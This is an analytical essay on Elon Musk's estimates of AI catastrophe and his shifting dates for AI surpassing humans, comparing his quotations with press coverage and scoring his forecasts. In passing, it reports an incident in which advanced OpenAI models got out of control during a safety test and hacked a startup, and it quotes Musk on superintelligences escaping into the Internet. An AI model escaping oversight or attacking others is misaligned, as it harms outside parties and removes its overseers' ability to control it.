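# Elon Musk's estimates of AI catastrophe and his predictions of when AI will surpass humans

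## How to read one of Musk's AI forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned publicly about AI since 2014 and has helped build it for almost as long. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That November, researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory tried to change his mind over dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, but failed (Metz, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018). A year later he helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a non-profit research company with himself and Sam Altman as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Musk gave it $38 million, left after about three years, and in 2023 launched a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He later sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit purpose, but a federal court dismissed the claims in May 2026 because he had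 filed too late (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). SpaceX had bought xAI that February (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026).

Musk makes two kinds of forecast about AI. He estimates the chance that it ends in disaster, usually at 10 to 20 percent, and he predicts dates by which it will have surpassed humans. The terms used in both kinds of forecast are loosely defined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though in April 2024 Musk set a higher bar, defining it as AI smarter than the smartest human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through an irreversible collapse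 of civilisation. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.

Musk's dates mostly concern either the single-human milestone, when AI becomes smarter than any one human, or the all-humans milestone, when AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reprints an April 2024 statement in which Musk dated both. Musk said AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (2025), and that the total computing done by AI would "probably exceed all humans in 5 years" (2029). A reader who confuses the two milestones will therefore misdate the forecast by about four years.

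### Five things to establish

Most people meet these forecasts in a headline, which is somebody else's summary. To judge one, a reader has to work back from it:

1. Find Musk's own words in a recording, a post or a transcript, and note the day he said them. A recording is best, because transcripts contain mistakes.
2. Identify the event. "Smarter than any human", "able to do anything a human can do" and "AGI" may sound alike, but a machine could satisfy one and fail another.
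3. Find the horizon, meaning the period within which the forecast says the event will happen. Count it from the day he spoke and not from the day an article appeared.
4. Find the probability, or note that he gave only a word. When he launched the Grok 4 model in July 2025 he asked aloud whether AI would be bad or good for humanity, and answered that it would most likely be good, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025). "Most likely" suggests better than even. Nobody can get 80 percent out of it.
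5. Write down what would count as true and what as false, before looking at how things turned out. Forecasters call such a test a resolution criterion.

People tend to skip the last item, and this causes most of the later arguments. A bet is one way to make people address it, since both sides have to agree on what counts as winning. Marcus says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on his AI dates and got no answer.

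### The Riyadh appearance of October 2024

On 29 October 2024, Musk spoke by video link to the Future Investment Initiative, an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Peter Diamandis, founder of the prize foundation XPRIZE, interviewed him for 22 minutes. The talk is good practice because Musk makes both kinds of forecast within about a minute of each other, and New Atlas' *Elon Musk* gives the main passages with timestamps, so anyone can listen for the exact words.

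Timestamps matter because news reports quote the same remarks differently. New Atlas quotes Musk as saying there was "some chance, which could be 10 to 20%, that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, has "sub chance" instead, probably a mishearing of "some chance". That error is harmless, but the same article also omits "possibly" from the start of his forecast that AI would match any human "within the next year or two", which makes the forecast sound more certain. Both New Atlas and Bloomberg (2024) include the word.

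Musk did not define what he meant by "goes bad". In the same part of the talk he called AI "a significant existential threat", which suggests that extinction was at least part of what he had in mind, but he put no number on that remark. He also said that "the cup is 80% full, maybe 90%". If this means an 80 to 90 percent chance of a great outcome, then the chances of great and bad outcomes add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a future that is merely disappointing. So "bad" may include everything short of great, such as mass unemployment or a dictatorship that runs on AI. Or he may have been speaking loosely and not meant the figures to cover every possible future. In a 2025 interview he was much more specific but still gave no definition. According to the automated transcript at PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, he again gave 80 to 90 percent for "awesome", and for the other 10 percent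 a "not awesome situation like Terminator", referring to the films in which machines set out to exterminate humanity.

He also set no deadline, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. However well things have gone by 2030 or 2050, the bad outcome may still come later. The probability is the clearest part of the forecast, but it is a range whose top is double its bottom, and "could be" softens it further.

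Even if Musk specified the event and the date, his estimate would be hard to test against what happens. A 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster means at least an 80 percent chance of no disaster, so a good outcome would not show that the estimate was too high. If the disaster is extinction, nobody would be left to assess the estimate afterward. Readers can still check whether Musk gave the figure, whether he gives the same one on other occasions, and how it compares with the estimates of people who have set out their reasoning.

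Forecasts with dates are easier to check. Musk told Diamandis that AI would be able to do anything any person can do, "possibly within the next year or two". This is close to the single-human milestone, though it describes what AI can do rather than how smart it is. Counting from the day of the talk, the period ended on 29 October 2025, or on 29 October 2026 if he is allowed the full two years. Both dates have passed, so a reader can now judge whether the forecast was right.

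The claim is also sweeping, so in principle it is easy to test, because one thing that some human can do and no AI can do would refute it. In practice, the two sides would argue over which tasks count. Musk did not say how reliable the AI would have to be, whether an unreleased system would count, or whether he included physical work such as plumbing or nursing. He may have included physical work, since he talked at length about humanoid robots in the same interview. In a post of August 2026, which Marcus reproduces, he limited a similar forecast to "anything digital", excluding whatever requires "shaping atoms", which makes it much easier to fulfil. It is probably fairest to write two tests, one for all human work and one for only work done at a computer, and to report the result of each.

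Musk's "possibly", taken literally, fits any outcome, but he treated one to two years as what he expected when he based a second date on it. He said AI would do what all humans can do combined about "three years from that point. So like 2029, 28, something like that." Three years after late 2025 or late 2026 is late 2028 or late 2029, which matches the years he named. Readers can therefore fairly hold him to one to two years as an expectation, though not as a promise.

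The second date, for the all-humans milestone, has not yet arrived. It will be hard to tell whether AI has reached that milestone, because there is no agreed way to measure what eight billion people can do combined, and Musk has described it differently at different times. In April 2024 he spoke of the total amount of "sentient compute", in Riyadh of what all humans can do, and in July 2026 of the "sum of human intelligence". Sentient compute is roughly a quantity of hardware, and AI could surpass the human total while people still did many things better. The second date also depends on the first. If the single-human milestone slips by two years and the gap stays at three, the all-humans milestone slips too, and Musk could say that he had the gap right. But he named calendar years, so a reader can still judge the forecasts by those.

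Musk also forecast in passing that AI, which he said is getting "10 times better per year", would be 10,000 times better in four years, or perhaps 100,000 times. The first figure is the correct multiplication, but the forecast can't be checked because he didn't give a unit for "better", which he granted was "a difficult thing to quantify exactly".

### How reports distort the forecasts

The most common fault in reports of Musk's forecasts is exaggerating the outcome he described. Protothema's *Shocking statement from Musk* (2024), a Greek report on his October 2024 Riyadh talk, turned "goes bad" into "going very badly" in the headline and into an extremely negative direction for the planet in the text. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, writes that Musk had earlier warned of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". She does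 not name the occasion, and it cannot be the October 2024 talk as New Atlas quotes it, because that quotation gives no probability of extinction. But Musk has described the risk more starkly at other times. heise's *Musk warns* reports that he gave a 20 percent chance of the "annihilation of humanity" at a different Riyadh event, the Saudi-US Investment Forum of May 2025. An extinction figure is therefore not always a journalist's invention, but it needs to be supported by its own dated quotation rather than the one from October 2024.

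Editors also prefer a single number to a range. The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* (2024) gives the upper end in its headline and the full 10 to 20 percent in its text. AGBI's *Leaders all agree* (2024), on the same conference, uses the lower end and reports a 90 percent chance that AI would be good for humanity. A reader who saw only those two figures might think Musk had doubled or halved his estimate within a week. Occasionally a report also adds a deadline. Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk appeared at "Desert Davos" warning about AI turning bad* (2024) attaches "by the end of this decade" to the 10 to 20 percent, perhaps by carrying over the 2028 and 2029 dates from the forecast next to it. That phrase would give an otherwise untestable claim an end date of 2030.

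People can also mistake old figures for new ones. Ingham covered Musk's July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, and in the remarks on risk that she quotes, he gives no percentage and says only that the risk was "not zero". She added the 10 to 20 percent figure as background and marked it as earlier. If someone retells the story without the word "previously", the figure will look like a new estimate from 2026. Marcus deliberately used this kind of confusion in his September 2026 post, which he opened with Musk's "bold new prediction" before revealing that the quotation came from April 2024.

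Ingham's headline also confuses the two milestones. Musk said AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years, which is the all-humans milestone. Removing "the sum of" and changing "may" to "will" makes him seem to say that AI will need until 2031 to outdo a single person. That would look like a six-year delay, because in April 2024 he gave 2025 as the date for the single-human milestone. But his earlier date for all humans combined was 2029, so the comparable delay is about two years.

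### His commercial interest

Musk was raising money when he spoke in Riyadh. xAI had raised $6 billion that spring at a valuation of $24 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it was in talks for a new round at a valuation of about $40 billion. Verdict lists the Saudi investment company Kingdom Holding among the spring round's investors. According to Bloomberg, the governor of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund sat in the front row at Musk's talk. In December xAI (2024) announced that it had raised another $6 billion from investors that included Kingdom Holding and the state investment funds of Qatar and Oman. The list it published is incomplete and does not include the Saudi sovereign fund. Musk now has more to gain from being believed, because SpaceX, which includes xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026.

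Marcus writes that Musk's projections miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". The charge is somewhat plausible for the dates, since believing that AI will soon do anything a person can do makes shares in an AI company look cheap. It fits the catastrophe estimate less well. A warning might scare investors off, or it might attract them by implying that the product will be enormously powerful, so self-interest could explain either a high estimate or a low one. Musk was also calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, before OpenAI existed and nine years before xAI did.

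A forecaster's financial stake is a reason to check his forecasts more carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong, and people who build a technology may know things about it that outsiders do not. It is sensible to look at how his earlier forecasts turned out. Musk told Diamandis that he is "often optimistic on timing", and complained that the press reports when he is late but not when he is early. His examples were Tesla's Shanghai factory, finished in 11 months when he had expected about 18, and its Nevada factory, finished in 18 months when he had expected two years. He controlled both building projects, whereas when AI will surpass people depends on research at a dozen rival laboratories, so finishing factories early is weak evidence that he can predict it.

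## His estimates of the chance that AI goes badly wrong

Musk has regularly given a percentage chance of disaster only since March 2024. The table lists his main statements, including those where he gave no number. The percentages refer to different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable.

| Date | Place | His words | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Deleted comment on Edge.org | "something seriously dangerous" | Unspecified danger from AI | Five years, ten at most | None |
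| 2017 | Talk to Neuralink staff | "a five to 10 percent chance of success" | Making AI safe | None | 5–10% (of success) |
| May 2023 | CNBC | "small" but "not zero" | AI destroys humanity | None | None |
| November 2023 | London, with Rishi Sunak | "not zero percent" | AI "going bad" | None | None |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10 or 20 percent; he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton | AI ends humanity | None | 10–20% |
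| 2024 | All-In podcast | An 80/20 split | Good outcome against bad | None | 20% |
| October 2024 | Riyadh | "goes bad" | Undefined | None | 10–20% |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "only a 20% chance of annihilation" | Annihilation | None | 20% |
| March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | 10 to 20 percent | Killer robots wipe out humanity | Five to ten years | 10–20% |
| May 2025 | Riyadh | "annihilation of humanity" | Extinction | None | 20% |
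| April 2026 | Federal court, Oakland | "It could kill us all" | Extinction | None | None |
| July 2026 | *The Economist* | "not zero" | Risk from AI and robots | None (the interviewer suggested ten years) | None |
| September 2026 | Chinese state television | Available in Chinese translation | Humans "being replaced" | None | 10% |
| October 2026 | Walter Isaacson's podcast | Available in Chinese translation | Threat to human survival | None | None |

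### The 2014 deadline

In November 2014 Musk commented on an article at Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. The comment soon disappeared, but *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, preserves the text. Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", and added "10 years at most". One reader suspected that a crank had impersonated him, partly because the ten-year limit seemed too confident for Musk. Another then pointed to a press article reporting that the comment was genuine and that Musk meant to write something longer.

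The ten years ended in November 2024. Musk gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast as they would a 70 percent chance of rain. He may not have been predicting an event, since a risk can exist for ten years without anything happening. But "at most" sets a limit, which makes little sense unless he expected something to happen by then.

It is less clear what he expected, and the forum's readers disagreed about it at the time. One would have counted the forecast as true if bots eliminated 10 percent of jobs, or if software became better than people at captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Another replied that these were ordinary problems for policymakers and that Musk was talking about software out of control. The second reader has the better case, because Musk went on to write that the leading companies hoped to keep bad "digital superintelligences" from "escaping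 into the Internet". Nothing like that had happened by November 2024, so on the most natural reading he was wrong. He gave no probability, so there is no way to say how badly.

In July 2026, about 20 months after the forecast's deadline, OpenAI disclosed an incident closer to what he had described, though it did not involve superintelligence. Some of the company's most advanced models had got out of control during a safety test and hacked a startup, according to a BBC report republished in Oslobođenje's *'Uživajte u vožnji'* (2026).

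### The percentages from 2017 to 2025

Musk first gave a percentage in 2017, when he showed a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and told them, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success." The remark comes from *Rolling Stone*, and The Independent's *AI is highly likely to destroy humans, Elon Musk warns* adds in brackets that success meant making AI safe. The headline is the newspaper's inference, since Musk had not said how likely AI was to destroy humans.

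A 5 to 10 percent chance of making AI safe implies a 90 to 95 percent chance of failing to. It is tempting to set this beside the later 10 to 20 percent and conclude that his fear has fallen by more than three quarters. But failing to make AI safe is a different event from annihilation, just as a badly designed reactor may run for decades without melting down. Suppose, for simplicity, that safe AI never destroys humanity. Then:

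chance of annihilation = chance that AI is unsafe × chance that unsafe AI annihilates humanity

If AI has a 90 to 95 percent chance of being unsafe, as in Musk's 2017 figure, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing everyone, as in his later one, then unsafe AI must have about an 11 to 22 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone could hold both views if he thought unsafe AI would usually not kill everyone. Musk never said how likely he thought unsafe AI was to do so. He sounded gloomier in 2017, but the two figures don't show whether his estimate changed, or by how much.

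On CNBC in 2023, Musk called the chance of destruction "small" but "not zero", and ten months later he put it at 10 or 20 percent. He had more likely put a number on a vague belief he already held than become more pessimistic, although few people would call a one-in-five chance of extinction small. At the Abundance Summit, a conference for executives and investors, he supported the estimate only by saying that he probably agreed with Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in modern AI.

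After that, his estimate hardly changed. He gave Rogan 20 percent in February 2025, Cruz 10 to 20 percent in March, and an audience in Riyadh 20 percent in May. He stated the range loosely, and these small differences show no trend. His tone varied more than his estimate. With Rogan, he presented the top of his range as good news, calling it "only" a 20 percent chance.

Musk told Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction from AI within five to ten years. This is the most useful of his estimates because it is the only one with a defined event, a probability and a deadline. They recorded the conversation at the White House, and it was released on 17 March 2025 (Singju Post, 2025), so the deadline falls between March 2030 and March 2035. If the risk is spread evenly over the full ten years, the chance of extinction is roughly 1 to 2 percent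 each year. Extinction in 2025 or 2026 was therefore unlikely even if Musk is right, and the fact that it didn't happen is almost no evidence against his estimate.

### The *Economist* interview of July 2026

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Musk for 90 minutes at a Tesla factory in Texas. After he predicted that AI would surpass all humans in five years and said humans were unlikely to be in control in ten, she reminded him that he had once given a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. She said he had sounded worried then but now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view.

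In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript published by the website CEOInterviews.AI, Musk said the risk from AI and robots was still "not zero". He said he had come to a "philosophical conclusion to look on the bright side" and saw no way to stop AI's momentum. He sometimes thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

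Minton Beddoes then put the figure to him a second time, asking whether he still thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would mean the end of humanity. "Well, in the long run, we're all dead, of course," Musk said. He then brought up the heat death of the universe, physicists' prediction that everything will eventually cool and spread out evenly. If that is how things end, he said, "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

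This does not answer the question, because she was asking about a danger within ten years, as she pointed out, and the heat death of the universe is far further off. Musk neither repeated his old figure nor withdrew it. "Not zero" could mean 20 percent or 0.01 percent, and he had used the same words in 2023, before he began giving figures.

Several outlets nevertheless reported the figure as Musk's current view, although it was Minton Beddoes who stated it in the interview. CEOInterviews.AI's summary says Musk maintains that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance, but the transcript below it contradicts this. *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), gives a 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in its headline, but the article reports only that Musk did not deny the risk. *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026),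 from the Russian agency АПН, presented 10 to 20 percent as part of his present forecast. The BBC's report gave no percentage.

### Whether he has become more optimistic

Musk had also avoided numbers that spring. On 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony in the lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury in Oakland that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes him more fully, as wanting an outcome like *Star Trek* and not "a James Cameron movie like Terminator". The word "could" shows only that he thinks extinction is possible, which was already clear from his record.

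Musk gave a percentage again on 23 September 2026, in an interview with China's state broadcaster CCTV. *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (陈, 2026) reports in Chinese that he put the probability of a prosperous future at 90 percent and the risk of "being replaced" at 10 percent, and said this risk made AI safety a serious matter. The Russian news site Life.ru described the 10 percent only as a negative scenario in *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

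"Being replaced" more likely means machines taking the place of the human species than people losing their jobs to robots. Elsewhere in the interview, Musk described robots that do every task people can think of, and an economy in which money hardly matters, as part of the *good* 90 percent. He is therefore unlikely to have counted the same loss of work as the bad 10 percent. The quotation is a translation, though, and his English words would be better evidence.

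On 9 September, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported the senator's claim that Musk had told him AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity. The figure is probably old and should not count as a new estimate, because Cruz may well have been recalling their podcast of March 2025.

Ten percent is the bottom of Musk's usual range, and he had already used it in 2025, so it is weak evidence that he now thinks disaster less likely. His view of what should be done about the risk has clearly changed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Katie Miller that "I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't", and that he had had AI nightmares many days in a row, according to the transcript at Singju Post. Seven months later he doubted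 that anyone should press a stop button even if there were one. He has not strictly contradicted himself, since slowing AI down is different from stopping it, but he has become much more comfortable with a risk that, judging by his numbers, he rates about the same.

### Why he builds AI anyway

Musk supports building AI despite these odds because he thinks the good outcome is much more likely than the bad one, nobody can stop AI, and taking part is better than watching. He repeated the last two points in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired on 20 October 2026. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) gives an abridged Chinese version of the interview. Musk said that the threat to human survival remained and that he had never denied it, but that no individual could halt a worldwide race. He added that a participant, unlike a bystander, might at least have some means of correcting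 the technology's course.

In July, Minton Beddoes had tested the first step by asking Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if he thought it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. The transcript attributes the reply "Yes, but you can't do anything about it" to Musk, but its speaker labels are unreliable at this point. It assigns the next remarks to the interviewer, although they describe founding OpenAI and are obviously Musk's. The "yes" may therefore mean that he would board the rocket or that he accepted her point, or it may be part of something she said. The Chinese journalist 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, understood Musk to be saying that he would board, and then that all anyone can do is reduce the probability of a bad outcome.

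Accepting such a risk would be in character for Musk. At the Grok 4 launch, he said he would like to be around to see what AI brings even if it turns out badly, Fortune (2025) reported. But the risk from AI also falls on the other eight billion people, who, unlike someone boarding a dangerous rocket, have not chosen to take it.

Even if a good outcome is likely, whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much there is to gain and lose. Suppose the alternative to AI is that life carries on roughly as it is. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking on average only if abundance would add more than a ninth of the value that extinction would destroy. With a 20 percent chance, it must add more than a quarter. Some people would say that it does, given how much poverty and disease there is to end. But extinction also destroys every later generation, and with them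 any chance of reaching the same abundance more slowly and at lower risk. If a ten-year delay would halve the danger, hurrying gains the world ten years of abundance, which is little compared with an extra 5 or 10 percentage points of extinction risk. The case for hurrying is stronger if delay would not make AI much safer, or if some other catastrophe is likely in the meantime. Musk himself named a global thermonuclear war as something that could derail the good future.

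His real defence is the second step. If nobody can stop AI, everyone is already on the rocket, and asking whether to board is pointless. This is a fair reply to someone who blames him for the existence of the risk, but it doesn't support his remark about the stop button. That remark assumes AI can be stopped, so it is justified only if the benefits outweigh the danger, and he has not shown that they do.

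Musk probably also overstates how far AI is beyond control. One person cannot halt it, but governments and companies acting together might be able to slow it, and Musk's own proposals assume that they could. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he suggests that the leading laboratories, including the Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. He told Isaacson that if rivals found a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, its maker would have to postpone the release and fix it. Companies that can delay one dangerous model have some influence over the pace of all of them. Musk also proposed to CCTV a working group on AI safety regulation, with China and the United States as the most important members.

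Musk's own history is evidence against the third step. He told Minton Beddoes that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had something close to a monopoly on AI, and that former OpenAI staff went on to found Anthropic, now the leader. This accelerated AI, he said, "which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration, and that one can "be sad about it or join the club". Another person might have concluded that founding laboratories to make AI safer tends to speed up the race. xAI lowers the risk only if its work on safety reduces the risk by more than its competition with other laboratories increases it, which is harder because xAI is behind. In September 2026 Musk told CCTV that the latest Grok was not as good as Anthropic's newest model and that he expected to catch the front-runners sometime in 2027. A laboratory that trails has little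 influence over how the leaders build their systems, and it has to race to gain more. *The Economist* remarked that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

Musk has explained what xAI would do differently. He told Isaacson that the most important principle of AI safety is to build systems that seek the truth and are curious about the universe. He argued that forcing a model to accept two contradictory statements as true could drive it to extreme behaviour. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to bring the crew to their destination and also to hide the mission's purpose from them. It plans to satisfy both by delivering them dead. He also argued that a curious AI would find a human civilisation spreading to other planets more interesting than a lifeless universe, and would therefore want to keep it.

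The point about contradictory orders is sensible, although HAL is fiction and conflicting instructions are only one way for an AI to go wrong. The argument from curiosity is much weaker. Truth-seeking shapes what an AI believes, and an AI could know everything about people without caring what happens to them. Being interesting would not protect people much either. Biologists find mice interesting and experiment on them, and an AI that valued humanity as a specimen might do the same to people, or keep only a few thousand of them. Musk's own comparison is not much more reassuring. He told Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, leaving them mostly alone inside a boundary. He has not said how far truth-seeking would reduce his estimate of 10 to 20 percent, or whether that estimate already assumes that someone will build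 AI this way.

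## His dates for AI smarter than humans, checked against events

Several of Musk's dates for AI to overtake people have now passed. The table lists his main dated forecasts except the Riyadh one. Where he gave a number of years, the date in brackets counts from the day he spoke.

| When he said it | Where | Single-human milestone or near equivalent | All-humans milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Twitter, on a survey of AI researchers | 2030 to 2040 | None |
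| July 2020 | *New York Times* | Under five years (by July 2025) | None |
| May 2022 | Twitter | AGI by 2029 | None |
| November 2023 | DealBook Summit | Under three years (by November 2026) | None |
| March 2024 | X | End of 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | End of 2025, or "within two years" | Five years (2029) |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | None | 2029 or 2030 |
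| January 2026 | Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | *The Economist* | None | About five years (2031) |
| August 2026 | X | Anything digital, by the end of 2027 | None |
| September 2026 | X | Better than humans in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | None |

Musk has moved his dates earlier as well as later. The researchers in the 2017 survey expected machines to outperform people at everything in about 2060, and Musk replied that 2030 to 2040 was a closer estimate. By 2020 he had moved his date up to 2025. He gave 2029 in 2022, returned to 2025 in 2024, and has since moved the date later.

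Some of the entries are less definite than they look. In 2020 Musk said the world was "headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans" and put the time frame at under five years. The quotation appears on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that logs failed AI forecasts, where it is marked as incorrect. But Musk went on to say that this only meant things would get "unstable or weird", so he may have been dating the start of an upheaval. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, so 2029 was the latest he expected it. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) instead presents 2029 as the earliest date, reporting that Musk had forecast that full AGI "wouldn't be achieved until 2029".

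The August 2026 post was a reply to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. Free Press Journal lists the fields Musk supposedly named, including law and accounting, but it took the list from a summary circulating on X. The post that Marcus reproduces does not list any fields.

### How far the dates have slipped

Musk said in April 2024 that AI would exceed all humans combined within five years, and in July 2026 that it would do so in about five years. Over those 27 months, his predicted date moved later by the same amount, from spring 2029 to summer 2031, so by his estimates AI had come no closer to the milestone. His other forecasts were also about five years out. At Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, he said "Probably by 2030 or 2031, call it 5 years from now", according to PPC Land. MITSMR Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence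 in 5 Years* quotes a 2026 reply to Diamandis in which he said "4 or 5 years".

Musk's date for AI smarter than any single human has slipped about as fast, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 or 2028 in the 29 months to September 2026. This comparison is rougher because the predicted event also changed. In his September post, Musk was replying to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reports, in Russian translation, that Musk called this too conservative and said AI would surpass humans in all fields. Surpassing humans in every field is harder than being smarter overall than any one person, so the more demanding test may explain some of the delay. The August forecast set a less demanding test, since it left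 out physical work.

Even a good forecaster's date can keep slipping. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of reaching a milestone each year, whatever happened the year before, expects to wait five years on average and can consistently keep saying "five years" until it happens. But Musk reasons from a rising curve, so his predicted wait should get shorter over time.

### The argument from computing power

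In the April 2024 interview with Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk gave his two dates after describing how fast AI was growing. He said that the hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, "if not every 6 to nine months", and that this growth and "many, many software breakthroughs" made a curve that "looks insane".

Hardware would have increased about 180-fold in 27 months if it grew tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold if it grew tenfold every nine months. Yet he still put the all-humans milestone five years away. Hardware may have grown much more slowly than he said, the milestone may have needed far more of it than he had assumed, or he may never have calculated the five years from the growth curve.

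Predicting a date from a growth rate also requires a starting figure. Suppose AI's total computing power is a thousandth of humanity's. It would match humanity's in three years if it grew tenfold a year, or in ten years if it doubled every year. If the starting figure is a millionth, both periods double. Musk gave no starting figure, and estimates of the human brain's computing power vary enormously.

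His growth rate fits the gap between his two dates better. At tenfold a year, the amount of hardware grows 10,000-fold in four years. For AI to go from matching one person to matching eight billion in that time, there must already be enough hardware to run about 800,000 copies of the first human-level system when it appears. That is plausible, because companies build AI to serve millions of customers at once. But copies share their weaknesses, so if a system cannot read a certain kind of diagram, running eight billion copies of it would not help.

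The argument is weakest for the single-human milestone, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match the best person at everything, or whether more computing power would be enough. Musk has also named obstacles to the growth in computing power. Tangermann reports in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years* that Musk blamed a chip shortage for delays to the next version of Grok. In another 2024 talk, recounted by the Chinese portal Sina, he expected a shortage of step-down transformers, which lower the voltage of electricity for data centres. At Davos he said that the world might soon make more AI chips than it could switch on, because electricity supply grows by only 3 to 4 percent a year. If he is right, the number of chips can grow tenfold without a tenfold increase in working AI hardware.

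### Scoring the forecast for the end of 2025

Musk told Tangen that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On a strict reading, he was predicting that AI would be better than the best human at every intellectual task by the end of 2025, and he was wrong. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but several teenagers solved all six. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 percent at its launch that month and about 19 percent in November.

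On a looser reading, AI only had to be better at most of the expert tasks researchers had tested it on. The evidence for this is mixed. For its GDPval test, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to do samples of their own work, and had other experts compare the results with AI's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71 percent of comparisons, though the tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects such as animations and architectural plans. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard a client would accept.

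So at the end of 2025 AI could do many well-specified professional tasks about as well as a typical expert, but could complete very few whole projects. Musk was partly right on the looser reading, but this is still well short of his forecast, which compared AI with the smartest human rather than a typical expert. The other deadline he gave Tangen, "within two years", passed in April 2026, and four months later he was still forecasting that AI would become superhuman at digital work by the end of 2027.

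A Brier score puts a number on how wrong a forecast was. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way:

(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

Musk said "probably", which most people would read as something like 70 percent. Then:

if the forecast was false: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

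if the forecast was true: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

On the strict reading he scores 0.49, about twice as bad as a 50 percent forecast. On the most generous version of the looser reading he scores 0.09, which is very good. The choice of reading matters more than the exact percentage assigned to "probably". At 60 percent he would score 0.36 on the strict reading and 0.16 on the looser one, still worse than a 50 percent forecast in the first case and better in the second.

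A single score is also weak evidence about a forecaster. Someone whose 70 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time still scores 0.49 on the three in ten that don't come true, and averages 0.21 overall. Several of Musk's forecasts have passed their dates, but they are versions of the same claim, so they are mostly right or wrong together and are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts.

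### The forecast for the end of 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of the year, or 2027 at the latest. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, he has a much better case than he had a year ago.

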